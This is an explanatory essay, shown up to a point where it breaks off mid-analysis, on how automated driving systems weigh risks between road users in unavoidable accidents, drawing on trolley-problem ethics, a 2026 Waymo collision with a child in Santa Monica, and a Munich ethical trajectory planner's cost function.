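# Is human oversight enough when machines must trade off risks in unavoidable accidents?

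## Unavoidable accidents and the three points at which people can oversee them

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving while the system is switched on. Like a human driver, it can end up in an unavoidable accident, a situation in which every action still available to the vehicle carries a serious risk of harming someone. What the vehicle should do then, and who gets a say in that and when, are questions for ethics and law as well as engineering.

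Suppose an ADS is driving a car at 50 km/h along a city street. A pedestrian steps out from behind a van parked on the right, ten metres ahead, while a cyclist rides level with the car on its left. If the car brakes hard on a dry road (about 8 metres per second squared), it will still be moving at about 20 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian roughly a second later. If it also steers left, it should miss the pedestrian but may knock the cyclist down.

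Nobody deliberates in that second. The car follows the path chosen by its trajectory planner, the software that generates possible paths several times a second and picks the one with the lowest cost. People decided what goes into those costs months or years earlier, partly by writing numbers into the program and partly by choosing the data it learned from. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the industry's terms, counts avoiding crashes and making them less severe as part of what an automated driving system (ADS) does. A system that does all the driving therefore has some response to this street built in, whether or not anyone ever thought about it.

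An accident is "unavoidable" only in the last second. Ten seconds earlier, the car could have slowed down for the van. The philosopher Geoff Keeling calls the question of which values the software should reflect the "moral design problem". In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), he notes that writers on this problem have different dilemmas in mind. Some mean collisions in which at least one person must be harmed and the software can only choose how to distribute the harm. Others mean ordinary driving decisions, such as how heavily to brake before a crossing when a pedestrian might or might not step out. The two are connected because the weights the software gives to possible outcomes determine how fast the car passes the van and also help determine what it does when someone appears from behind it.

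### Risk and the trade-off rule

The pedestrian and the cyclist are both vulnerable road users, people with no vehicle body to protect them. The risk to each depends on the manoeuvre and is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity.

This example uses invented figures, with severity running from 0 (no injury) to 1 (death). There is a 70% chance that the pedestrian keeps walking, in which case braking in lane causes an injury of severity 0.3. If the pedestrian stops short, the car misses. Steering left avoids the pedestrian either way but has a 50% chance of hitting the cyclist, with severity 0.4.

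| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian's risk | Cyclist's risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Brake and steer left | 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the software simply adds up the risks, it steers into the cyclist's path, because the total is slightly lower. If it counts the cyclist's risk at 1.1 times the pedestrian's, say because the cyclist was in no danger until the car swerved, the weighted risk of steering left is 0.22 and the car brakes in its lane. Changing one weight by a tenth thus moves the danger from one person to the other. The trade-off rule is the part of the software, written or learned, that sets how much one person's risk counts against another's.

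The table is a small case of the standard model of decision under risk, which Keeling sets out for automated vehicles. The model starts from a list of possible worlds, ω₁ to ωₙ, exactly one of which is the actual world: the pedestrian keeps walking, the pedestrian stops, and so on. Each action *a* leads to an outcome *a*(ωᵢ) in each world. A credence function *cr* gives the system's degree of belief in each world, and a utility function *u* puts a number on the moral value of each outcome. The best-known decision rule, expected utility maximisation, selects the action for which

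Σᵢ *cr*(ωᵢ) × *u*(*a*(ωᵢ))

is largest. If *u* is just the severity of everyone's injuries with a minus sign in front, this comes to the same thing as choosing the lowest sum of risks. It need not be. Keeling allows *u* to register how a harm came about, for instance whether the vehicle killed the pedestrian or allowed the pedestrian to die.

Better sensors and better models of how pedestrians move will improve *cr* but not *u*, which includes the trade-off rule. An engineer who has never heard of a utility function still sets one, in effect, by giving every path a cost.

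Multiplying probability by severity is a simplification, and some philosophers think it leaves something out. According to Lillehammer's summary in *The Trolley Problem*, a recent essay collection, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless hold that imposing a risk is itself a kind of harm, and that innocent people have a right against it, though other considerations can override that right. On that view, the cyclist has some complaint even if the swerving car misses.

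### Who is driving

Who could step in during the emergency depends on the level of automation. SAE defines six levels, from 0 to 5, and three of them matter here. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes them in plain language.

At level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver is fully responsible and has to watch the road throughout. Strictly speaking this is not an ADS at all, since a person still does part of the driving. At level 3 the system does all the driving and the driver may stop watching, but must be available to take over on request. At level 4 the system drives within a limited service area and needs no driver, so anyone on board is a passenger. (Level 5 would remove the limits on where the system can drive.)

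On the street with the parked van, a level 2 driver ought to have been watching the road and could in principle brake, while a level 3 driver may legitimately have been reading. Under the standard, a level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks the driver to take over. This is sensible when the car is approaching roadworks, but it doesn't help when a pedestrian is one second away. At level 4 there may be nobody on board, and the standard lets manufacturers prevent a passenger from taking control, on the grounds that this can reduce the risk of a crash.

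A level also defines a person's role but gives little information about their conduct. SAE gives the example of a driver who uses adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but not steering, and fails to watch the road. That person is still the driver, despite neglecting the role. So the levels identify who was supposed to be watching, but not whether that person could realistically have done anything, which matters once someone has to take the blame.

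### The trolley problem

Most discussion of these cases begins with a thought experiment from Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, in which the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. Most people say the driver should steer towards the one. Most people are also appalled at a judge who frames and executes an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five hostages, although the numbers are the same. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced the judge with a surgeon who could cut up one healthy visitor to save five patients, and the driver with a bystander who happens to be near a switch. She gave the name "trolley problem" to the puzzle of why the bystander may turn the trolley when the surgeon may not operate. Lillehammer points out that the problem lies in the comparison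 between two such cases, so a single tragic choice does not pose it.

An ADS resembles Foot's driver more than Thomson's bystander. Foot argued that the driver has a duty not to injure the five and a duty of the same kind not to injure the one, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge, by contrast, would injure one person to aid others, and the duty to give aid is weaker than the duty not to injure. Thomson adds that a driver who does nothing still drives the trolley into the five. By the same reasoning, a car that brakes in lane and hits the pedestrian has injured the pedestrian, not merely allowed the injury. This is a reason against giving the cyclist extra weight in the example above, but not a decisive one.

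Road accidents differ from the tram case in two important ways, one of which is uncertainty. Foot's workmen are bound to die if the tram reaches them, whereas the planner has only probabilities. Foot conceded that a real driver could seldom be sure of killing the lone workman, who might find a foothold on the tunnel wall and cling on. She set this aside because she wanted to know whether the difference between intending a death and foreseeing it matters in itself, even when both deaths are equally certain.

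It is harder to set aside for road vehicles. Keeling quotes Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, who argue that trolley cases are a poor guide because reasoning about risks is "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts. Using the model given earlier, he replies that trolley cases can help only with *u*, that is, with finding out which features of an outcome matter, and that this question is the same whether or not the outcome is certain. He compares them with the ideal gas law, which describes gases that do not exist but is still informative about those that do. His reply seems right as far as it goes, but it assumes that whatever matters about a certain death also matters, in proportion, about a 10% chance of one. People who think imposing a risk is a wrong in itself may not accept that.

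The other difference is that the decision is a policy. A tram driver chooses once, for the six people in front of him, whereas a trade-off rule goes into every vehicle that runs the same software and applies to people nobody can yet identify. If a fleet met the emergency in the invented example a thousand times, simple addition would send the car left every time, for a total expected harm of 200 units instead of 210. In a single accident the two options look almost equal, but as a policy, always going left would put all 200 units on cyclists to reduce expected harm by about 5%.

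Setting a policy also means deciding whose values it should follow. Keeling also quotes Johannes Himmelreich, who objects that trolley cases ask for an individual's choice, while we face a social choice that calls for compromise between people who disagree. One response is to find out what people prefer, which was the aim of the Moral Machine, an online survey of choices in such dilemmas. Keeling accepts that a trade-off rule needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough. Even if a majority favoured an immoral rule, its immorality would be a reason to reject it.

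### Before the trip, during it and after the crash

People can control a policy made in advance at more than one point. Advance oversight is human control before the trip, through design choices, laws and approval. It is exercised by the engineer who sets the weight on a cyclist's risk, the manager who signs off the release, the legislature that forbids certain weights, and the authority that lets the vehicle onto the road. They have time to argue and consult, but they cannot see the actual pedestrian or cyclist and must decide for situations they can describe only in general terms.

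Live supervision, or control exercised while the vehicle drives, has the opposite problem. The supervisor, who may be a driver on board or a remote employee, can see the actual street but has about a second to act. Acting in time is even harder for remote staff. Much of the remote work on driverless cars is remote assistance, in which staff respond to the vehicle's requests or give it instructions, usually without steering it. They generally help only after the vehicle has run into difficulty and sent a request.

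Review after a crash consists of investigation, liability, punishment and correction. Reviewers may have recorded data and months to study it. They cannot undo the injury, but they can compensate the victim, assign blame and force a change in the software. That change then serves as advance oversight for later trips. Such corrections are more valuable with a fleet than with human drivers, because one correction reaches every vehicle that receives the update.

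Decisions made in advance affect the other two points of oversight. A company determines whether there will be any live supervision when it decides to build a level 4 vehicle rather than a level 2 one. What a review can establish also depends on what somebody earlier decided the vehicle should record.

### What "enough" could mean

People who ask whether human oversight is enough may be asking whether it reduces harm, whether the vehicle's choice reflects defensible human reasons, or whether someone can fairly be held responsible for that choice. A form of oversight can do well on one of these and badly on another.

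Reducing harm is the easiest to state, but it has to be measured against a baseline, which is the same vehicles without the oversight. If a car is safe and its supervisor never manages to intervene in time, the supervisor has contributed nothing to its safety.

A decision can lead to less harm without resting on defensible reasons. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If the automated car brakes, the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, he will die and the pedestrians will survive. Keeling assumes that braking is permissible and that requiring the car to kill the motorcyclist would be too demanding. Anyone who thinks that only the amount of harm matters will disagree, and will see no difference between demanding defensible reasons and demanding less harm. Those who think other reasons matter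 too have to say what they are.

The software does not have to work through those reasons itself. Keeling borrows a distinction from utilitarian ethics between a decision procedure, which is a method for deliberating, and a criterion of rightness, which explains why an act is right. Even if a planner trained on data contains no explicit rule about cyclists, people can examine how it distributes risk and ask whether they could justify the result to the cyclist.

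To be fairly held responsible for a choice, a person should have had some real control over what happened and some chance to foresee it. Thomson notes that the trolley driver, unlike the bystander, is charged by the company with looking after passengers and anyone else the trolley might harm. At level 4 nobody on board has that duty, so someone else has to take it on. At level 2 the driver has it, but if no driver could have reacted within the second available, this one lacked the control that would make blame fair. Moral luck, the dependence of blame or praise on factors the person did not control, complicates matters further, since two equally inattentive drivers may differ only in whether a pedestrian stepped out.

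People can be willing to take responsibility for a choice without knowing the reasons behind it. A manufacturer could promise to pay for every injury its vehicles cause, and keep the promise, even if nobody at the company had examined how its software weighs risk to a cyclist against risk to a pedestrian.

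## When a collision can no longer be avoided, and what choice remains

A car can avoid a pedestrian by braking only if the pedestrian is further away than the car's stopping distance. That distance, *d*, is the sum of the reaction distance, which the car covers before its brakes take hold, and the braking distance:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. A car that slows steadily takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop and averages half its starting speed, and multiplying these gives the braking term, *v*²/(2*a*). Because the speed is squared, a car going twice as fast needs four times the braking distance.

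Whether a collision can be avoided depends on the car's speed and the reaction time. In the earlier example of the parked van, the car was doing 50 km/h when a pedestrian stepped out ten metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 12 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. At 30 km/h, with an assumed reaction time of 0.2 seconds, it needs 6 metres and stops before reaching the pedestrian. A human driver at 30 km/h, with an assumed reaction time of one second, needs almost 13 metres and hits the pedestrian.

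The formula also works in reverse. If someone could appear at a distance *s*, the highest speed from which the car can still stop is

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*as*) − *at*

With the same deceleration and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the limit is about 40 km/h if people can appear no closer than ten metres ahead, 27 km/h for five metres and 15 km/h for two. A car that kept to this limit everywhere would never hit anyone who stepped out and stood still, but it would have to drive very slowly past every row of parked cars.

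Reaction time has to be measured from some starting point. In a laboratory this can be the moment a light comes on, but *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), a paper on modelling how road users respond to each other, notes that real traffic conflicts often have no clear stimulus to "start the clock". It builds on a proposal by Engström and colleagues to start timing at the first surprising evidence of a conflict, and to treat the response as a gradual accumulation of such evidence. This is a sensible way to measure how quickly people react, but it makes the starting point depend on what the driver expected. A driver who half expects a child to run out would be less surprised if one did, and may already have slowed down.

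### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The most detailed independent account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

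The empty car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle on the kerb side, walked round the front of it and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Suburban, a large SUV, limited the approaching car's view of her. She came from the car's left and it struck her near its right headlight, so she was most of the way across its path. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The fire department examined and released her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

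Waymo says in its blog post *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h) before contact. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph and the braking but gives no impact speed. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, copied on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists the impact speed as 6 mph, so both public figures for the impact come from Waymo.

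Nobody could have intervened before the collision. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb afterwards.

### The attentive driver in Waymo's model

Waymo wrote in its post that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph.

The model is presumably NIEON, the benchmark for Waymo's software in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022). The name describes a driver who is "non-impaired" and has "eyes on the conflict". Waymo's researchers fitted the model's response time to data from real drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began. Response time increases linearly with how long the surprising event takes to unfold, so the model responds faster to a sudden event than to a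 gradual one. Lowering the line's intercept makes the model respond faster, as if it were based on a quicker group of drivers, and Waymo sets the intercept lower for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

Once the modelled driver has reacted, the simulation tests braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, whereas a real driver has to choose one without knowing how it will turn out. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human population drives this well, since everyone looks away from the road at times. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the modelled driver removed 84% of the serious injury risk when responding to somebody else's mistake.

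So 14 mph is a demanding benchmark if the model is sound and Waymo applied it correctly. Outsiders can't easily check either for this crash, because the post gives the figure without the calculation.

At a constant deceleration of 8 m/s², a car takes about 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph and about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. These figures are an illustration, not a reconstruction of the crash. A car at 17 mph covers the 2-metre difference in roughly a quarter of a second, so if both drivers braked equally hard, Waymo's claim amounts to its car having braked a quarter of a second sooner. That small difference has a large effect, since a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph.

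In Waymo's comparison, "in this same situation" presumably means that the modelled human is also travelling at 17 mph, with the girl already emerging. That isolates the quality of the emergency response, which is what Waymo designed the test to measure. It leaves open whether an attentive person would have been driving at 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

### How fast to approach

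The same illustration can be run with different approach speeds. Suppose the car always has the same 3.2 metres in which to brake.

| Approach speed | Speed at contact |
|---|---|
| 15 mph | none: the car stops about 0.35 m short |
| 16 mph | about 2 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 20 mph | about 12 mph |
| 25 mph | about 19 mph |

A car approaching at just under 16 mph could have stopped in time. The table slightly understates the benefit of a lower speed, because a slower car also covers less ground while it reacts. It would also have arrived later, when the girl, who was nearly across, might have been out of its way.

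Caution can also make up for slow reactions. On the same assumptions, a human who approached at 13 or 14 mph and braked a quarter of a second later than Waymo's car would also have hit the girl at about 6 mph. Waymo's comparison accounts for the software's reactions but not for the possibility that a human driver would have slowed down beforehand.

NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of young pedestrians. Its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area, and describes the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's later account, based on video, describes the queue at the stop sign instead of a double-parked SUV. The correction matters a little for the question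 of caution, because a driver should expect doors to open and children to get out of a line of cars waiting outside a school at half past eight.

It is unclear whether the Waymo car was speeding just before the crash, because the NTSB has not published the car's speed as it left the 15 mph zone. The NTSB says the crash happened about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of that zone, in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argued that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier, since it was doing 17 mph so soon after the 15 mph zone ended. That doesn't follow, because if the girl appeared about 5 metres ahead of the car, it had some 7 metres after the boundary in which to gain 2 mph. An acceleration of 0.9 m/s² would have been enough, which is gentle for a car that has just turned a corner.

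Even if the robotaxi kept to every speed limit, it may have been going too fast for the conditions. Many people would have driven faster, though. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, who directs the Autonomous Vehicles and the City Initiative at the University of San Francisco, says that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones when many humans do not, and that a faster car would have done much more harm. The last row of the table supports him. But he is comparing Waymo's cars with typical drivers, while NHTSA is asking whether the robotaxi was appropriately cautious, and typical drivers may not be cautious enough either.

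More caution would have caused little delay here, since driving 100 metres at 15 mph instead of 17 takes less than two seconds longer and the car had no passenger. As a policy it would cause more, because the software would have to slow every car in the fleet for every similar queue, and the traffic behind would slow too. Somebody has to decide how many seconds of delay are worth a given reduction in the risk to a child who may or may not be there. At Santa Monica, a good part of the ethical choice lay in that decision about approach speed, which people could have made without time pressure.

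Waymo's reasoning on this point is not public. NHTSA asked the company how it determines the speed limit in a school zone and how its cars detect children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions, but the answers are blank. The NTSB still had the case open in early September 2026, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since.

### Whether a well-designed car ever meets a dilemma

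Some engineers would say that only the approach matters, because a car that approaches every situation properly never has to choose whom to hit. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), an article on the French motoring site Caradisiac, reports a video interview in which David Twohig, a former Waymo director, made this case. He said that engineers, unlike journalists and philosophers, do not discuss the trolley problem, because an automated car must never end up in such a situation. Designers, he said, build the car to avoid these situations and never to react too late, as a human might. The article adds that Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which develops automated trucks, also rejects the trolley problem as unrealistic.

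"Must never" is hard to fault as a design goal, for the reasons the table above shows, but it is much weaker as a prediction. By Waymo's own account, the car in Santa Monica detected the girl immediately and braked hard, and it still hit her. The company's test engineers don't assume that good design makes collisions impossible either. Kusano and colleagues expect human road users to keep causing the same conflicts they do now, and they class some test scenarios as "unavoidable", meaning that even the modelled attentive driver could not avoid a collision.

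A collision can be unavoidable without being a dilemma in Twohig's sense. In Santa Monica, vehicles were queued to the car's left, and the girl was running towards its right. Braking lowered the risk to her and, as far as anyone has reported, endangered no one else. The car had no trade-off between people to make in the last second, so the crash is evidence against the claim that a good design never reacts too late, but not against the claim about dilemmas.

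In Keeling's account, Himmelreich makes a more careful version of the claim, which is that a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to face a dilemma, while one going fast enough to face a dilemma probably lacks the control to decide who gets hurt. A rough calculation supports the point about slow cars. It assumes again that the tyres can deliver 8 m/s², either for braking or for steering, and that the car must swerve 2 metres sideways to miss someone.

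| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 27 km/h (17 mph) | 3.6 m | 5.4 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 9.8 m |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 19.6 m |

Below about 40 km/h, the car can stop in less distance than it needs to swerve, so braking works whenever swerving would, without putting anyone beside the car at risk. Above that speed, some obstacles are too close to brake for but far enough away to swerve around. At 50 km/h, these are the ones between 9.8 and 12.1 metres ahead, a stretch the car covers in about a sixth of a second. If a pedestrian appears there while a cyclist is riding alongside, the software must choose between hitting the pedestrian and endangering the cyclist. Because the stretch is so short, this will be rare at city speeds, but it can happen.

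At 100 km/h the stretch is nearly 29 metres long, which is a problem for the second half of Himmelreich's argument. He could reply that a car at the limit of its grip doesn't go exactly where the software steers it, which the calculation ignores. The calculation also ignores the time a car needs to build up sideways movement, so it makes swerving look easier than it is. Speed alone therefore doesn't rule out dilemmas, but it limits them to fewer situations than the thought experiments suggest.

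Keeling thinks the relevance of trolley cases doesn't depend on any of this. He opposes the "Not Going to Happen Argument", which has two premises. The first is that trolley cases bear on situations in which someone must be harmed and the vehicle has to distribute the harm. The second is that automated vehicles will not face such situations. The conclusion is that trolley cases are irrelevant to how the vehicles should be programmed. The usual reply is to deny the second premise with an example, such as an automated car crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus swerves into its lane. The car can brake and hit the bus or steer away and hit the side of the bridge. Keeling instead grants the second premise for the sake of argument and points out that the conclusion still doesn't follow. The argument also needs the premise that a type of case is relevant only if vehicles will encounter it, which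 he rejects with his comparison to the ideal gas law.

De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm and that trolley dilemmas will not help anyone build better vehicles. Keeling agrees that the dilemmas won't help, but says that complaining about this is like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. If the goal means that harm is the only thing that matters morally, it is a moral claim, and imagined cases can test it. Anyone who accepts that claim has to say that a surgeon may kill one patient to save five.

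This shows that dilemmas can't be dismissed as irrelevant just because they won't happen. It doesn't show that engineers should spend much time on them, which seems to be Twohig's concern. If dilemmas are very rare, whatever philosophers learn from them will have to be useful mostly in ordinary driving, such as when deciding how fast to pass a queue outside a school. Trolley cases don't help much there, because they weigh lives against lives, while choosing a speed means weighing a small delay for many people against a small chance of seriously injuring one.

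Twohig's prediction is harder to judge because no one appears to have counted the crashes in which an automated vehicle had a real choice between victims. In the preprint *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) used NHTSA crash reports and Californian records of test drivers taking back control, and concluded that the main technical failures were errors of perception and classification. The preprint deserves little weight because it gets basic facts wrong, such as dating Uber's fatal crash in Tempe to October 2018 instead of March. If they are right, though, some vehicles may face a choice between victims without detecting it, because the software has failed to recognise one of the people involved.

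Waymo's testing method, as Kusano and colleagues described it in 2022, would not supply the count either. It scores how well the car handles the original conflict. If the car swerves into the next lane and somebody else then runs into it, the test does not cover that later risk. A swerve could therefore earn credit for missing a pedestrian and lose none for endangering a cyclist behind. The method also does not concentrate on unavoidable collisions, because the car and the modelled driver would both fail to avoid them and comparing the two would reveal nothing. Waymo also uses other methods.

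American crash reports have the same gap. The Santa Monica report, in Platform Aeronaut's copy, has entries for the weather, the type of road, the airbags and the severity of the injury, but none for the other manoeuvres open to the car or the people they would have endangered. NHTSA came closer to requesting this information when it asked Waymo for video of the crash alongside the paths the software had planned and the movements it had predicted for the people nearby, with a brief explanation of the decisions that led to the collision. Waymo's answers are also blank in the public copy.

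## How driving software weighs one person's risk against another's

Some planners calculate the danger that each available manoeuvre would pose to each person nearby, which American crash reports leave out. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe how one such planner works, from the first candidate path to the final choice. They built it at the Technical University of Munich and tested it in simulation. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), explains the steps more fully.

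### From candidate paths to a risk for each person

The planner starts by generating candidate paths. It describes any position by its distance along a reference route and its sideways offset from that route. It then combines several offsets with several speeds and draws a smooth curve to each combination, so seven offsets and ten speeds would give 70 candidates. Each path covers the next two seconds. The car carries out the first step of the best path, and the planner begins again from the new position.

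Geisslinger chose two-second plans because longer ones took more computing time and brought no significant improvement. Two seconds is long enough to stop at city speeds, since a car braking from 50 km/h at 8 m/s² stops in about 1.7 seconds. A car braking at the same rate from 100 km/h would still be moving at about 42 km/h when the plan ended.

The planner also has to predict where everyone else will be. A neural network called Wale-Net takes up to two seconds of a road user's past positions, the past positions of others nearby and an image of the road layout. For every tenth of a second ahead, it gives an expected position and a spread around it, in the form of a two-dimensional normal distribution. A pedestrian's next position is therefore a cloud of more and less likely points. The probability of a collision at that moment is roughly the share of the cloud that lies inside the outline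 of the car:

*p* ≈ ∬ *f*(*x*, *y*) d*x* d*y*

Here *f* is the density of the cloud, and the integral covers the area the car would occupy on that path.

This calculation includes only people the sensors have detected. The girl in Santa Monica, hidden behind a large SUV, would not have affected how it scored any path until she came into view. The 2022 planner leaves out a proposal the same group made in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021), which was to give paths close to a hidden area a slightly higher collision probability. This could make the car slow down beforehand.

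To estimate how badly a collision would hurt each party, the planner first works out how abruptly it would change their speed. For road user 1 in a collision with road user 2, the change is

Δ*v*₁ = *m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos *α*)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle of the collision. The square root is the speed of one relative to the other, and the fraction assigns most of the change to the lighter party. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 36 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by less than 2.

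A second formula turns this change into an estimate of harm, *H*, between 0 and 1:

*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*₂))

The researchers fitted the constants to NHTSA crash data, separately for people with and without a vehicle body around them. The value of *c*₂ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. They deliberately left out age, sex and property damage.

*H* is the probability that the collision causes at least a serious injury, meaning grade 3 or higher on a six-grade medical scale. Geisslinger and colleagues did not want to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, and this measure lets them avoid doing so. But a manoeuvre likely to break someone's thigh bone can therefore get the same score as one likely to kill.

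Fitting the curve involved other ethical decisions. The American data made a crash on the driver's side look worse than one on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is occupied more often, so the researchers made the two sides equal. Because a car cannot detect how many people are in the vehicles around it, the planner counts each vehicle as one road user, and a full bus counts the same as one cyclist.

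Multiplying *p* by *H* gives a risk for each road user at each moment of a path. The planner keeps the highest value as that road user's risk, *R*. Adding the values would count the same collision several times, because a car that might hit a pedestrian after 0.5 seconds might also hit them after 0.6.

### The cap and the cost function

Before comparing costs, the planner sorts its paths into four groups: those the car physically cannot drive, those that lead to a collision if everyone moves as predicted, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid paths. It chooses only from the best non-empty group. Suppose a car comes up behind some cyclists. If overtaking would exceed the maximum acceptable risk and staying behind would not, the car has to stay behind, however much time it loses.

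In an unavoidable accident, every path exceeds any sensible cap, so the planner picks the path with the lowest risk cost and ignores travel time and comfort. The cap therefore protects people mainly by keeping the car out of such situations. Geisslinger and colleagues leave its value open. They suggest the safety of human drivers as a first indication, but expect people to accept the vehicles widely only if they are much safer than human drivers.

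For valid paths, risk competes with other aims:

total cost = *k*₁ × risk cost + *k*₂ × mobility cost + *k*₃ × comfort cost

The mobility cost rises when the car is slow to reach its destination, and the comfort cost rises when the car drives jerkily. The ratio of *k*₁ to *k*₂ therefore determines how much delay the software accepts for a given reduction in risk, which was the open question about the car's approach speed in Santa Monica.

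The risk cost itself has four terms:

risk cost = *w*₁*B* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M* − *w*₁*D*

| Term | How the planner calculates it | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | the average of all the risks *R* | little risk overall |
| *E* | the average difference in risk between two road users, over all pairs | an even spread of risk |
| *M* | the highest harm *H* that anyone might suffer, raised to a power *γ* of at least 1 | no very severe outcome, however improbable |
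| *D* | each road user's risk times their share of responsibility *r*, added up | nobody at risk through their own fault |

Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles because each leads to odd choices when applied alone. The last principle, responsibility, is subtracted, so the risk to someone who caused the danger counts for less. A road user can become responsible by breaking a traffic rule, driving a heavy vehicle, or being the one with room to prevent the crash, like the driver behind in a rear-end collision.

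The formula for this deduction in the 2022 preprint has a flaw. The term *B* divides each person's risk by the number of road users, *n*, but *D* does not. Together, the two terms multiply a person's risk by *w*₁(1/*n* − *r*), which is negative whenever *r* is greater than 1/*n*. With three road users, greater danger to anyone who bears more than a third of the responsibility would improve a path's score, unless *E* or *M* cancelled the effect. The thesis divides *D* by *n* as well, so the factor becomes *w*₁(1 − *r*)/*n*, which stays positive because *r* is below 1. In the thesis, Geisslinger warns that without such a safeguard the car could deliberately try to increase the risk to the person responsible.

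### Three manoeuvres and three answers

Suppose the car on the street with the parked van now has someone on board and could also steer into a parked car. The risks in this example are invented.

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Occupant | Total | Highest single risk | Total outside the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake straight | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 | **0.13** | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Brake and move left | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.15 | **0.07** | 0.13 |
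| Brake and steer into a parked car | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 | **0.02** |

A planner that minimises total risk brakes in a straight line. One that minimises the risk to the worst-off person moves left, and one that minimises the risk to people outside the car steers into the parked car. The three planners use the same sensors, predictions and harm model, and differ only in the trade-off rule.

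The planner that minimises the total is also sensitive to small errors. Suppose the pedestrian's risk of 0.12 under straight braking comes from a 30% chance of a collision and a harm of 0.4. If the true chance is 34%, and the pedestrian's other two risks rise in proportion, the totals become 0.146 for braking straight, 0.158 for moving left and 0.143 for steering into the parked car. An error of four percentage points has changed the choice from braking straight to steering into the parked car. The totals for these two options differ by only 0.003, but the change raises the occupant's risk from 0.01 to 0.12. The other two rules would make the same choices as before.

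We can now apply the Munich planner's cost function, leaving out responsibility and, for the moment, *M*. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both 1, the function gives 0.123 for braking straight, 0.083 for moving left and 0.127 for steering into the parked car, so the car moves left, the option with the lowest value. It moves left whenever *w*₂ is more than about a seventh of *w*₁. This distributes the risk more evenly but raises the total, and it puts a risk of 0.07 on a cyclist who would otherwise have had none.

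The term *M* depends only on harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst harm is 0.4 (to the pedestrian) if the car brakes straight, 0.5 (to the cyclist) if it moves left, and 0.2 (to the pedestrian) if it steers into the parked car. Judged by *M* alone, steering into the parked car is the best option. "Protecting the worst-off" can therefore mean moving left, if it refers to the highest risk, or hitting the parked car, if it refers to the most severe harm.

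With all three weights at 1, the exponent *γ* settles the matter:

| Manoeuvre | Cost if *γ* = 4 | Cost if *γ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brake straight | 0.149 | 0.134 |
| Brake and move left | 0.146 | **0.115** |
| Brake and steer into a parked car | **0.128** | 0.127 |

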